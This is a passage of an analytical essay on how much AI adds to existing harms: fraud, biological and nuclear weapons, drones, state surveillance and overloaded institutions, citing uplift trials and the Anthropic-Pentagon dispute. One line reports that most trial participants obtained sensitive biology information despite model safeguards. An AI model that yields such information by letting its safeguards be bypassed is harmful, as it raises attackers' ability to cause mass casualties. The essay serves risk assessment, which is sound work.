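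Proceeds from earlier scams also help scammers survive bad luck. In one of Herley's examples, an attempt costs $20 and about one in a thousand succeeds. A scammer who makes 1,000 attempts has a 37% chance of finding no victim and losing $20,000. An established group can absorb that loss, but a beginner may have to give up or pursue only the safest targets. If an attempt cost $0.20, the same run of failures would cost $200, so beginners could afford to keep trying without earlier proceeds.

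## Does AI give weapon makers anything they lacked?

The saturation argument about weapons usually says that dangerous knowledge is already online, so an AI system that repeats it adds nothing. Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) made a careful version of this argument in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, written for RAND, an American research institute. They found that the worrying answers they got from chatbots "generally mirror information readily available on the internet", and thought this suggested that chatbots did not substantially increase the risk.

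Unlike fraud, which already costs billions of dollars a year, mass killings by small groups using biological or chemical weapons are very rare, so they could become much more common. The claim that AI cannot make this problem worse therefore has to be that information was never the limiting factor, and that something else keeps these attacks rare, such as a lack of materials or laboratory skill. A lack of people who want to attack would not be enough to support the claim, because AI could still raise the share of those people who are able to.

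It also matters whether people can use the information they find online. Mouton and colleagues mention the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, whose attempt to use botulinum toxin failed because it did not understand the bacterium. The cult could presumably have bought a microbiology textbook, but the book would not have told its members what they were doing wrong.

### A chain of necessary steps

An attacker has to plan the attack, get materials, do the laboratory work and deliver the weapon. As in the earlier cyberattack example, the chances for the steps multiply. This limits how much AI can achieve by helping with only one of them:

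largest possible increase from perfecting one step = 1 ÷ that step's present chance

Perfecting a step that already works half the time can at most double the chance that the whole attack succeeds, while perfecting one that works one time in fifty could multiply that chance by fifty.

The table applies this to a novice and a trained biologist, with invented numbers. Both have a 50% chance of making a workable plan, a 20% chance of getting the materials and a 10% chance of delivering the weapon. They differ only in the laboratory, where the novice has a 2% chance of success and the biologist a 60% chance.

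| | Novice's chance of success | Biologist's chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 0.02% | 0.6% |
| AI makes planning certain to work | 0.04% | 1.2% |
| AI raises laboratory success to 80% | 0.8% | 0.8% |

Help with planning doubles both people's chances of success, but it raises the biologist's chance by 30 times as many percentage points as the novice's. Help in the laboratory makes the novice 40 times as likely to succeed and the biologist only a third more likely. If delivery had a 0.01% chance of working, neither could have more than a 0.01% chance of success, however much AI helped with the other steps.

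The calculation also depends on how many times people can try. A step that works 5% of the time has a 40% chance of working at least once in ten independent attempts. So AI that makes each attempt quicker can help an attacker who keeps trying, even if it doesn't make each one more likely to work.

### The first trials, in 2024

Mouton and colleagues had 12 teams of three researchers role-play planning a biological attack. Four teams had only the internet, and the other eight also had one of two chatbots from the summer of 2023. Each team had seven weeks to write a plan, and each member could spend up to 80 hours on it. Experts then scored each plan from 1 to 9 on biological feasibility and separately on operational feasibility.

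The researchers combined the two scores by multiplying them and taking the square root, so that a strength in one could not make up for a failure in the other. A plan that scored 9 for biology and 1 for operations would get 3 overall, whereas an ordinary average would give it 5. The researchers found no statistically significant difference between the scores of teams with and without a chatbot.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports a larger trial, with 50 biologists who had PhDs and 50 students. Half of each group had only the internet, and half also had GPT-4. They answered written questions about five stages of making and using a biological weapon. Average accuracy was higher with GPT-4, by 0.88 points out of 10 for the biologists and 0.25 for the students, but neither difference was statistically significant. The biologists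 who had GPT-4 used a special version that did not refuse dangerous questions, so these figures don't show that experts benefit more than students.

OpenAI's researchers also noticed that participants found detailed protocols online more easily than expected. That supports the first half of the claim, that the information is already available.

Neither trial is strong evidence for the second half, that AI adds nothing. Walsh (2024) pointed out that the same score differences in both trials could have been statistically significant with many more participants. OpenAI acknowledged that its trial could detect only very large effects. In the RAND trial, differences between the people on each team probably mattered much more than access to a chatbot. Both trials also tested written answers from models that are now several generations old.

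### Novices at a desk

Later trials of written and computer-based work found larger effects. Anthropic had found no significant uplift from Claude 3 in a 2024 trial with 30 experts, but it reported uplift of 2.53 times from Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times from Sonnet 4, both released in 2025, according to a comparison of trials in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026). (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Opus 4, partly because of these results.

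*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest published trial of this kind. The 57 participants had little or no experience of complex biology experiments. They were given difficult questions and programming tasks related to biosecurity, and had up to 13 hours for some of them. Participants who could use several AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those who had only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

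Both groups could search the internet, but the group with AI did about four times as well. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that AI adds nothing because the information is already online. The group without AI must have had difficulty finding the right information, understanding it and applying it to a particular problem.

The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores. That comparison is weaker because the experts could not use AI and had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. AI models working alone often did better than novices using them, so the novices were not getting all the help the models could give. Nearly 90% of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

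But these tasks cover only the steps in making a weapon that someone can do at a desk. A person could give perfect written answers and still be unable to grow a cell in a dish.

### Eight weeks in the laboratory

The AI testing organization METR (2026) reports that by early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Nobody knew whether it could help a beginner do the physical work.

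Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI helps novices with laboratory work. The 153 participants, who had little laboratory experience, worked alone in a laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly gave 77 of them access to the leading AI models of mid-2025, without the filters that normally block dangerous answers. The other 76 had only the internet.

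In the AI group, 4 people (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 (6.6%) in the internet group, a difference far too small to be meaningful. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 69% succeeded compared with 55%, but even that difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62. People with AI also got further through the tasks, with higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. In the cell-growing task, they succeeded about six days sooner and needed fewer attempts.

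The trial gives fairly good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent virologists, but it does not rule out an effect large enough to matter. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19% of the internet group to finish the core tasks, and so few people did that the trial lost much of its statistical power. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing, a trial like this would have missed the effect almost two-thirds of the time.

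The trial also didn't test getting materials or setting up a laboratory, and participants did the tasks separately instead of carrying a whole project through. A weapon maker would have to do all of these things, and AI might help with some more than others.

### Where the novices went wrong

Some people took this result as proof that hands-on skill was the barrier, and others thought the models had not been good enough. Researchers from RAND and the biosecurity organization SecureBio looked for the answer in the participants' chats and laboratory notebooks (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*).

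They concentrated on one task, in which participants had to choose the right components and a suitable method, then assemble the components by hand. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing correctly because the correct components were among those they requested. But the notebooks showed that many of them then used the wrong ones. The table shows the AI group's results at each stage of the task.

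| Stage | People who reached it | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Started the trial | 77 | |
| Requested materials | 60 | 78% |
| Used the right components | 33 | 55% |
| Also used a suitable method | 29 | 88% |
| Completed the task | 12 | 41% |

If all 60 people who requested materials had received and followed correct advice, and 41% of them had then managed the assembly, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. If the advice had stayed the same but everyone had been skilled enough to do the assembly, 29 would have completed it. So bad choices held people back almost as much as lack of skill did. The estimate of 25 may be too high, though, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory.

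The reanalysis found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants and handle badly worded questions better. A new trial with current models could therefore find a larger effect. But this was only one task, and better advice would not help much if few people completed the others.

### Can people learn the hands-on part?

Much laboratory skill is "tacit knowledge", or know-how that is hard to put into words. An experienced biologist may recognize at a glance that some cells are unhealthy without being able to say exactly how they can tell. If making a weapon requires a lot of tacit knowledge, an AI system that only writes text cannot supply it.

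Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* defends this view with examples from the Soviet weapons programme. Scientists at one institute developed an anthrax weapon and sent detailed protocols and samples to a factory in Kazakhstan. The factory still took five years to produce the weapon. Its staff could not fill the gaps in their knowledge until scientists from the original institute came to work beside them, and adapting the process to the new site took another three years.

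She argues that some of this knowledge belongs to teams and organizations, so no single person has all of it. A novice also can't tell when an AI system's instructions are wrong. To turn a biological agent into a weapon, someone still has to produce it in quantity, keep it stable and deliver it. Most assessments of AI cover only the earlier stage of obtaining the agent.

Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), who work at SecureBio, reply in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the term covers skills that differ greatly in difficulty. Diagnosing a completely new kind of failure can take years to learn, while basic manual techniques take days with a teacher or weeks without one. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and related subjects in 2022, and even teenagers do genetic engineering projects. Jia, Bostock and Mak believe that the simplest ways to cause harm need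 only basic skills.

A passage that Turner (2026) quotes in *October 2026 links* does not go as far as saying that these skills alone would prepare someone to make a weapon.

Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, also think that relying on tacit knowledge as a barrier creates a false sense of security. They point to a Norwegian ultranationalist who taught himself enough chemistry to build a large bomb, and report that three AI models from 2024 gave accurate guidance on a laboratory procedure for recovering a live virus. The Norwegian example shows that a determined amateur can learn difficult practical work, but he did it without AI. The models' guidance, though accurate, is useful only to someone who can carry it out.

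The laboratory trial partly supports both positions. More than half of the people who had only the internet learned to grow cells within eight weeks, far more than Hong and colleagues had expected for a skill that people usually learn from a mentor. Both groups rated YouTube their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model, so video can apparently convey some of what text cannot. But only 9 of the 153 participants finished the core tasks, and none had to do the later work that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes.

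The two sides also have different attackers in mind. The Soviet programme needed to mass-produce a standardized weapon, which is much harder than growing a small amount of a pathogen. Her evidence is strong for projects like the Soviet one, and weaker for a small group that would settle for a crude weapon. In either case, her argument that novices can't spot errors is weaker when the advice is correct, because there are fewer errors for them to miss.

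### Experts and automated laboratories

All the larger laboratory studies tested novices, who start with so little chance of success that even a big relative improvement may leave them harmless. A trained biologist already has the hands-on skill that novices lack. In the invented example above, help with planning benefited the biologist 30 times as much as the novice.

GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* warns that AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, let experts test and improve far more designs than before. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026), RAND researchers found that AI agents could begin to operate specialized biology software. The researchers did not establish whether the agents could use it to design anything dangerous, and recommended testing that next.

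Some evidence suggests that trained people have sought this kind of help. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) describes five cases that Anthropic disclosed in September, in which scientists used Claude for biological research that worried the company. Anthropic blocked the conversations. These cases are a reason to run trials with experts as well as beginners, though they do not show that anyone intended to make a weapon or learned something they could not have found elsewhere.

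Machines could also replace some of the hands-on work. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, describes AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University where AI agents plan molecular biology experiments from ordinary written requests and run the equipment, so the person making the request needs less skill. But people built the laboratory, prepared its supplies and dealt with some breakdowns, and its published experiments did not involve living cells or animals. For now, an attacker would need access to a rare and expensive facility whose staff might notice the misuse.

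If such laboratories become common, hands-on skill could stop being the limiting factor even if AI never teaches it to anyone. Controls on who can use the laboratories and what they can order would then matter more.

### What companies conclude, and why nobody has a reliable number

Companies still reach reassuring conclusions from small trials. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a November test in which 20 people wrote plans for reconstructing a dangerous virus with help from either Reflection's Beam model or another model, Kimi K3. The company concluded that neither model gave novices material help. But the sample was small and included an extreme outlier, and comparing two AI models cannot show how much either adds to an internet search. Reflection says it has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

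According to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), uplift may generally be much greater for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work. That fits both large 2026 trials. It also means that knowledge tests are becoming less useful. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that many standard test questions are no longer informative, and that recent gains are concentrated in the difficult questions that experts consider most relevant to real attacks.

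Anterola and colleagues tried to work out how much biological risk an AI model would have to add to cross a numerical threshold. They had used the expected-harm formula to produce illustrative dollar estimates for cyberattacks, but judged the biological evidence "too thin" to support a number. Cybercrime happens constantly, so researchers have losses and attack rates to start from, but mass-casualty biological attacks are so rare that researchers know little about how many people attempt them or where those attempts fail.

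Without a number for how much AI adds to the risk, nobody can currently show that it adds nothing, or that it has made such an attack ten times more likely.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters estimated that a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a future repeat of the laboratory trial found that AI made novices five times as successful. They therefore expected the likelihood of an outbreak to rise much less than success in the laboratory, which makes sense if other steps or other causes also matter. But the same forecasting project had predicted that 27% of the AI group in the original trial would finish the core tasks, about five times the actual figure.

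*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025. On average, they gave AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, even if governments and companies took practical steps to prevent it. This is limited evidence about weapons, because a catastrophe could mean either a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, and cyberattacks alone could cause losses on that scale.

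### Nuclear weapons: a ceiling on damage, but not on risk

The claim that AI adds little is much more convincing when applied to a group that wants a nuclear bomb. The basic principles have been public for decades, and the scarce input is highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which a chatbot can't supply. AI could still help a government that has its own nuclear industry, or help smugglers avoid detection, so even here the claim depends on what the main obstacle is now.

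For countries that already have nuclear weapons, the harm per success in the formula is close to its maximum. The world has roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads, and the United States and Russia own nearly 90% of them. A war in which both countries used most of their arsenals would destroy so much that more or better warheads could add relatively little harm. People sometimes call this "overkill".

But expected harm also depends on how likely a war is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a full nuclear war would kill two billion people and has a 0.5% chance of happening each year. The expected harm is then 10 million deaths a year. If AI raised the chance to 0.6%, it would add two million expected deaths a year without making any weapon more destructive.

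AI might do this through the systems that warn of an attack. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged that it was a false alarm, and he was right. The chance of war by accident depends both on how many false alarms there are and on how people respond to them:

chance of accidental war per year = false alarms per year × chance that leaders act on one

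Suppose there is one serious false alarm every ten years and leaders have a one in 1,000 chance of acting on it. The yearly chance of war from a false alarm is then one in 10,000. An AI system that halves the number of false alarms also halves the chance of war, provided leaders remain as sceptical of alarms as before. But if they trust the improved system more and become ten times as likely to act on its alarms, the chance of war rises fivefold, to one in 2,000.

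If AI made hidden submarines or mobile missiles easier to find, a government might fear losing its nuclear weapons in a surprise attack and be quicker to launch them. AI could also help officers check a warning against other evidence, which would give leaders more time to think. In November 2024, the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Human control would rule out the most direct danger, a machine that launches missiles by itself, but the person deciding may still depend on information from an AI system.

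### Drones: when numbers matter

Nuclear arsenals are already so large that adding to them changes little, but the damage from small armed drones depends heavily on how many an attacker can use. Both sides in the war in Ukraine use cheap drones in very large numbers, but many of these drones need a trained pilot and a radio link that the enemy can jam. A drone that uses AI to find or follow a target by itself depends less on both.

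How much this adds depends on what was scarce. Suppose an army has 1,000 pilots who can each fly five attack drones a day, and its factories make 6,000 drones a day. Drones that need no pilots would raise the number of attacks from 5,000 to 6,000 a day, an increase of 20%. If the factories could make 50,000 a day, the number of attacks could rise tenfold. The drones might also hit more often. If jamming stops 80% of piloted drones but only 40% of autonomous ones, three times as many get through. (All these numbers are invented.)

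Harm can even grow faster than the number of drones. If a base can shoot down 50 drones in one attack and an enemy sends 60, ten get through. If the enemy sends 120, 70 get through, so twice as many drones do seven times as much damage. Soldiers call this a saturation attack. It works in the opposite way to the saturation argument, because every drone beyond the defence's limit gets through.

Defenders can use AI too. If autonomous interceptors let a base stop 110 drones instead of 50, an attack by 120 is no worse than an attack by 60 was before, because 10 get through either way. Attackers could then send more, and the result would depend largely on whether drones or interceptors cost less.

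For an army with plenty of artillery and missiles, some of these drones would replace other weapons. If the army already destroys every target it can find, more drones will add little unless they also find new targets. A small armed group without artillery or missiles has much more to gain, because cheap autonomous drones could let it attack from a distance for the first time.

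## Where states already collect almost everything, what does AI add?

AI could add a great deal of harm using only data that governments already have, if human labour is what limits how they use it. Phones record where people go, banks record what they buy and cameras record who walks past, and collection may well be close to its limit in many countries. Some people conclude that privacy has already gone, so AI cannot take away any more of it. But a recording usually does little harm until somebody reads it, connects it with a particular person and acts on it, and those steps have needed a lot of human labour.

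### What it took to watch people closely

The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time employees and 189,000 unofficial collaborators by 1988, according to BStU, the German agency that looked after its files. DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008) puts the country's population at 16 million. That is one full-time employee for every 176 people, or one employee or collaborator for every 57. At the same ratios, the United States would need about 1.9 million full-time employees and 4 million collaborators.

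These figures somewhat overstate how many people did surveillance, because some employees guarded officials or checked passports. They also combine two kinds of work. Informers mostly gathered information, which phones and cameras now do for almost nothing, while other staff had to read the reports and decide what to do about them.

*Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance* (Bankston and Soltani, 2014) estimated how much cheaper it had become to track a person's location. It started from *United States v. Jones*, a 2012 US Supreme Court case in which police had attached a GPS device to a suspect's car and tracked it for 28 days. The table shows the paper's estimates of what it would cost federal agents to follow someone for that long by different methods.

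| Method | Cost per hour | Cost for 28 days |
|---|---|---|
| Five cars following in secret | $275 | $184,800 |
| One car following a radio beeper | $105 | $70,760 |
| GPS device on the suspect's car | $0.36 | $240 |
| Location data from the phone company | $0.04 to $4.17 | $30 to $2,800 |

The beeper still needs two agents on duty all the time, so it saves much less than GPS, which needs agents only to attach and remove the device.

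GPS devices added to police power even though the police could already follow any one suspect in public, because the devices let them follow thousands of people at once. The FBI had 3,000 in use at the time of the ruling in United States v. Jones. Following that many people by car would have taken 15,000 agents at any given moment, or about 50,000 working 50-hour weeks in shifts. The FBI had 13,785 agents in total.

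Justice Samuel Alito wrote in his opinion in the case that before computers, the greatest protections of privacy were "neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". Bankston and Soltani propose that when technology removes a practical protection, the law should replace it. Under their proposal, courts would treat a new method as violating a reasonable expectation of privacy if it costs a tenth as much as the old one or less. GPS falls well below that threshold, so it would count as a violation, while the beeper would not. They admit that the factor of ten is somewhat arbitrary.

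### Why cheap collection makes cheap reading more valuable

Bankston and Soltani left out the cost of reviewing information after it is collected. That cost hardly mattered when agents had to follow a suspect by car, but it matters a lot now.

Suppose an analyst paid $50 an hour needs ten hours (an invented figure) to go through a month of someone's movements. If the police tracked that person with five cars, free analysis would save only 0.3% of the total cost. With a GPS device, analysis would be $500 of a $740 total, so making it free would let the same budget cover three times as many people. With the cheapest phone data, the budget would cover almost 18 times as many. As with free writing in a propaganda campaign, the saving is limited by the task's share of the total cost, so AI adds more when collection is already cheap.

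The security expert Bruce Schneier makes a similar argument, without numbers, in *The Internet Enabled Mass Surveillance. AI Will Enable Mass Spying* (2023). He distinguishes surveillance, which records where people go, whom they talk to and what they buy, from spying, which finds out what they say. Computers made surveillance cheap enough to apply to everyone, but spying stayed expensive because somebody had to listen to the conversations and make sense of them. Governments could search for particular words, but people could easily avoid them. A language model can summarize an hour-long meeting or sort millions of conversations by topic.

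Schneier also points out that stored data lets a government investigate the past. It can therefore use a better AI system to analyze messages people sent years earlier, when nobody had time to read them. In that case the harm increases even if the government collects nothing new.

This was a forecast, and much of the more recent evidence is also about what AI makes possible. Bang and Gallagher report in *Pentagon feud with Anthropic shines light on AI's role in mass surveillance* that US agencies buy location and web browsing data from brokers, who get it from advertising markets and other commercial tracking. Sauvik Das, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told them that language models can infer things the data does not state, such as someone's personality or political views. Nicole Alvarez, a policy analyst, said that location data can reveal that a person has been talking to a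 lawyer or a reporter, and that surveillance on this scale would be impossible without AI.

These are informed opinions, and none is backed by a measurement of how much more an agency learns by using a language model. But they all concern what agencies do with data after collecting it, which the claim that "privacy is already gone" does not address.

### Listening to a million people

To see how much difference automation could make, suppose a government records the phone calls of a million people, each of whom talks for 20 minutes a day. It employs 200 analysts who each listen for eight hours a day, so they can cover 4,800 people, or about 0.5% of those recorded. Listening to everyone would take almost 42,000 analysts.

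Now suppose software analyzes all the calls and flags people who seem to be organizing a banned protest. It flags 90 of the 100 organizers and wrongly flags one in every thousand other people. An analyst spends half an hour checking each flagged person.

| | Before automation | After automation |
|---|---|---|
| People covered each day | 4,800 | 1,000,000 |
| Analyst hours each day | 1,600 | 545 |
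| Analysts needed | 200 | 68 |

The government now covers about 200 times as many people with a third of the staff, although it records no more calls than before.

How much a government gains from the software depends on what it already knew. If its analysts had been choosing people at random, they would have found about one organizer every two days, so finding 90 is a large gain. But if informers had already identified 60 of the 100 organizers, the software would add about 36 of the remaining 40. AI therefore adds least against well-known dissidents, whom a government may already be watching closely, and most against people it had no reason to suspect.

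### Facial recognition and protest in China

The best evidence on whether analyzing data adds anything to collecting it comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) studied local police purchases of facial-recognition AI. It combined records of almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 with news reports of 9,267 episodes of unrest, including protests, demands and threats.

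Police bought more facial recognition AI in the three months after unrest. This makes its effect hard to measure, because a simple comparison would show the most AI in the places with the most unrest and might suggest that AI causes protests. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, which local police cannot control. Certain weather conditions make unrest more likely, especially on days when there is also unrest elsewhere in the country. The researchers checked whether these conditions led to less unrest where police already had more facial recognition.

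An increase of one standard deviation in the police's past AI purchases cut the effect of the weather on unrest by about a quarter. In an invented example, weather that would normally lead to 20 extra episodes of unrest would lead to about 15. When police had bought both AI and high-resolution cameras, a similar increase cut the effect by about half.

The researchers could find that cameras reduced unrest only where police also had software to identify the people in the pictures, even though police were buying an average of more than 2,000 cameras per prefecture (an administrative area below the province) every three months. This is close to a direct test of the claim that AI adds nothing once cameras are everywhere, and the result contradicts that claim.

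However, the main estimate of a quarter is compatible with a true reduction of anything from almost nothing to about half. Police also decided how much AI to buy, so places with a lot of it may differ in other ways. Beraja and colleagues tested some of the most likely alternative explanations. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no significant effect, and neither past unrest nor the career ambitions of local officials seemed to explain the pattern. Beraja and colleagues don't claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

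The study also supports the idea that AI replaced labour. A year after buying AI, police departments hired fewer people, and a larger share of the new recruits had desk jobs rather than patrol jobs.

The harm also appears to compound. Within two years of winning their first police contract in an area with recent unrest, AI companies were producing about 49% more software, including products for ordinary businesses. They also became three times as likely to start exporting. One government's spending on political control can therefore pay for better tools, which the companies can sell to that government and to others.

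### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026, Anthropic and the US Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) fought publicly over what AI adds to existing data. Anthropic's contracts with the department did not allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" terms into its AI contracts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept them.

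The company refused. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), accepted that the government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. He objected that AI can combine these scattered and individually harmless records into "a comprehensive picture of any person's life", automatically and for huge numbers of people. So he accepted the saturation argument for collection but not for analysis.

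The negotiations seem to have broken down over the same distinction. Bang and Gallagher cite a New York Times report that Anthropic would let the National Security Agency (NSA) use Claude on classified material collected under the foreign intelligence surveillance law, but not on commercial bulk data about Americans. The Decoder's *Inside the Anthropic-Pentagon breakdown* also describes bulk data analysis as the issue that remained after the Pentagon was ready to concede other wording.

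The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over using AI on data the government could already buy is only weak evidence about how much AI adds. It would be odd for them to fight so hard if AI added nothing, but the Pentagon may have cared more about who decides how it uses its tools. In March it declared Claude a supply chain risk and ordered its removal. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, reports that an appeals court upheld this by two votes to one on 25 September. The majority's reasoning was about control, as it thought the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude to stop it from doing work the contract allowed.

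In a parallel case, a judge in California had already found that the Pentagon acted illegally. Anthropic asked for a rehearing of the appeal on 13 October. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably grant it.

In the meantime, OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon. After criticism, OpenAI added a ban on using its tools for domestic surveillance of Americans. The ban also covers the use of personal data bought from companies. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) says that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a new contract. The digital rights group EFF objects that the ban covers only "deliberate" surveillance, while agencies often rely on data they bought or picked up incidentally.

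### Courts, mistakes and a shortage of officers

Even if AI removes the shortage of analysts, other things may still limit the harm. Courts can forbid a search or throw out the resulting evidence, but only when the law applies. Bang and Gallagher cite a 2022 report from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence that found US agencies treated data bought from brokers as publicly available and so thought they needed no warrant. A promise to stay within the law can also weaken over time. Fortune's *OpenAI's Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (2026) notes that OpenAI's contract refers to existing laws and policies, and that the government could change those policies later.

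As surveillance becomes cheaper, budgets limit it less, so *Search and Seizure Budgets* (Brennan-Marquez and Henderson, 2023) proposes capping the number of searches and seizures in a given period, however little each one costs. But lawmakers would have to decide whether software that listens to a million people has carried out one search, a million searches or none.

Errors limit how useful AI is to a government, but they also harm people who have done nothing wrong. In the phone call example, the software flags about 1,000 innocent people and 90 organizers, so about 92% of those flagged are innocent. A careful police force might find that useless, but a government that wants to frighten people might not mind and could skip the half-hour check.

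Cameras that use AI to read licence plates can make more mistakes than a person watching traffic could. In Arkansas, police held a couple with a baby at gunpoint after a camera system wrongly identified their car as stolen, according to the Washington Examiner's *An AI camera error put a baby at gunpoint* (2026). The Flaw's *Surveillance Technologies* reports that one company, Flock Safety, scans 20 billion vehicles a month, and that its AI sends alerts and directions to officers within seconds. If only one scan in ten million led to a wrongful stop, a rate chosen for illustration, there would be 2,000 wrongful stops a month.

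Police still have to act on what they learn. If the government in the example can arrest only ten people a day, it will take nine days to arrest the 90 organizers, and the protest may be over by then. The shortage of officers would then limit arrests, and even better software would add little. However, the government no longer needs 132 of its analysts and could retrain some as police. It could also use punishments that don't require officers, such as cancelling a passport or freezing a bank account.

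Some abuses don't need a large organization. The Washington Examiner says that officers have used licence plate readers to stalk former partners. A single officer with access to a searchable database can do this in spare moments, whereas following someone by car would take whole days.

### When people already assume they are being watched

The saturation argument is more convincing about self-censorship than about arrests. Schneier expects people who know they are under constant surveillance to conform and censor themselves. This effect depends on what they believe, even if no one is listening. Someone who assumes that the police hear and understand every call already avoids saying anything they fear could be used against them, so better software cannot make them censor themselves further.

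But many people probably assume that their messages are stored and that nobody will ever look at them. Suppose someone wants to send a friend a joke about the president and thinks there is a one in 100,000 chance that an official will see it. They will probably send it. If they learn that software reads every message and reports one such joke in ten, they may not. These people could still censor themselves much more, even though they have assumed for years that their messages are stored.

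The Chinese study gives some indirect support for this. If being recorded were enough to make people stay home, cameras alone should have reduced unrest. Facial recognition may have worked partly by making people think the police would identify them. But it also helped police track down participants, and the study cannot separate the two effects.

Self-censorship might also level off because people get used to being observed, as the law review article *Privacy Nicks* (2024) argues they can. People who have stopped worrying about surveillance say more that a government could use against them, so arrests could rise even as self-censorship falls. A survey that asked only whether people felt free to speak would not detect the rise in arrests.

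*Privacy Nicks* is mainly about the effect on the law. Privacy rules often depend on what society considers normal, so each small intrusion that people accept weakens the legal defence against the next one, and the harm compounds. Bankston and Soltani's tenfold rule would be less vulnerable to this because it depends on how much the cost of surveillance has fallen, not on how much privacy people still expect.

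## Can AI make overloaded institutions worse?

AI helps police read what they have already collected, but many other institutions have to read whatever people send them. Editors, judges and software maintainers have limited time, and AI lets anyone write a convincing submission in minutes. Extra work does the most harm when an institution is close to its limit, contrary to the saturation argument, which suggests that an institution with more work than it can handle will hardly be affected by more.

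### Waiting lines near capacity

The simplest model of a waiting line describes an office where one person handles one case at a time:

average number of cases in the office = ρ ÷ (1 − ρ)

Here ρ (the Greek letter rho) is the share of the office's capacity in use. The table applies the formula to an office that can handle ten cases a week.

| Capacity in use | Average number of cases | Average time from arrival to decision |
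|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.2 weeks |
| 80% | 4 | 0.5 weeks |
| 90% | 9 | 1 week |
| 95% | 19 | 2 weeks |
| 99% | 99 | 10 weeks |

If new work takes up another 5% of capacity, the average number of open cases rises from 1 to about 1.2 in an office that was 50% busy, and from 9 to 19 in one that was 90% busy. The increase is larger in the busier office because cases arrive unevenly and it has little spare time to clear the backlog from a bad week.

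The formula assumes that cases arrive at random around a steady average, and that most are quick but a few take very long. It also assumes that nobody gives up waiting and that the worker never speeds up or gets tired. Real institutions differ, but the steep rise near full capacity also appears in more realistic models. *Fighting Fire with Fire*, which applies the same theory to academic journals, calls this rise a "capacity cliff".

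Above 100% of capacity, the formula no longer applies because the backlog keeps growing. If 11 cases a week reach an office that can handle 10, the backlog grows by 52 cases a year. The saturation argument is right that the office still finishes 10 cases a week, but waits get longer until some people give up.

### When staff can't tell which items are genuine

An institution can also lose good submissions among bad ones. Suppose an office can read 100 items a month and receives 80 genuine ones and 20 pieces of junk (all the numbers in this example are invented). It reads everything. AI then raises the junk to 320 items, and the staff can't tell which is which without reading them:

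genuine items read = capacity × genuine items ÷ all items

The office was already at full capacity before the flood. It still reads 100 items, but now out of 400, and only about 20 of the 100 are genuine. As a result, about 60 of the 80 genuine senders no longer get an answer.

A filter can recover much of this loss. If it removes 90% of the junk and wrongly removes 5% of the genuine items, the office reads about 70 genuine ones. If better AI writing gets half the junk past the filter, that number falls to about 32.

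### When most of the flood is real

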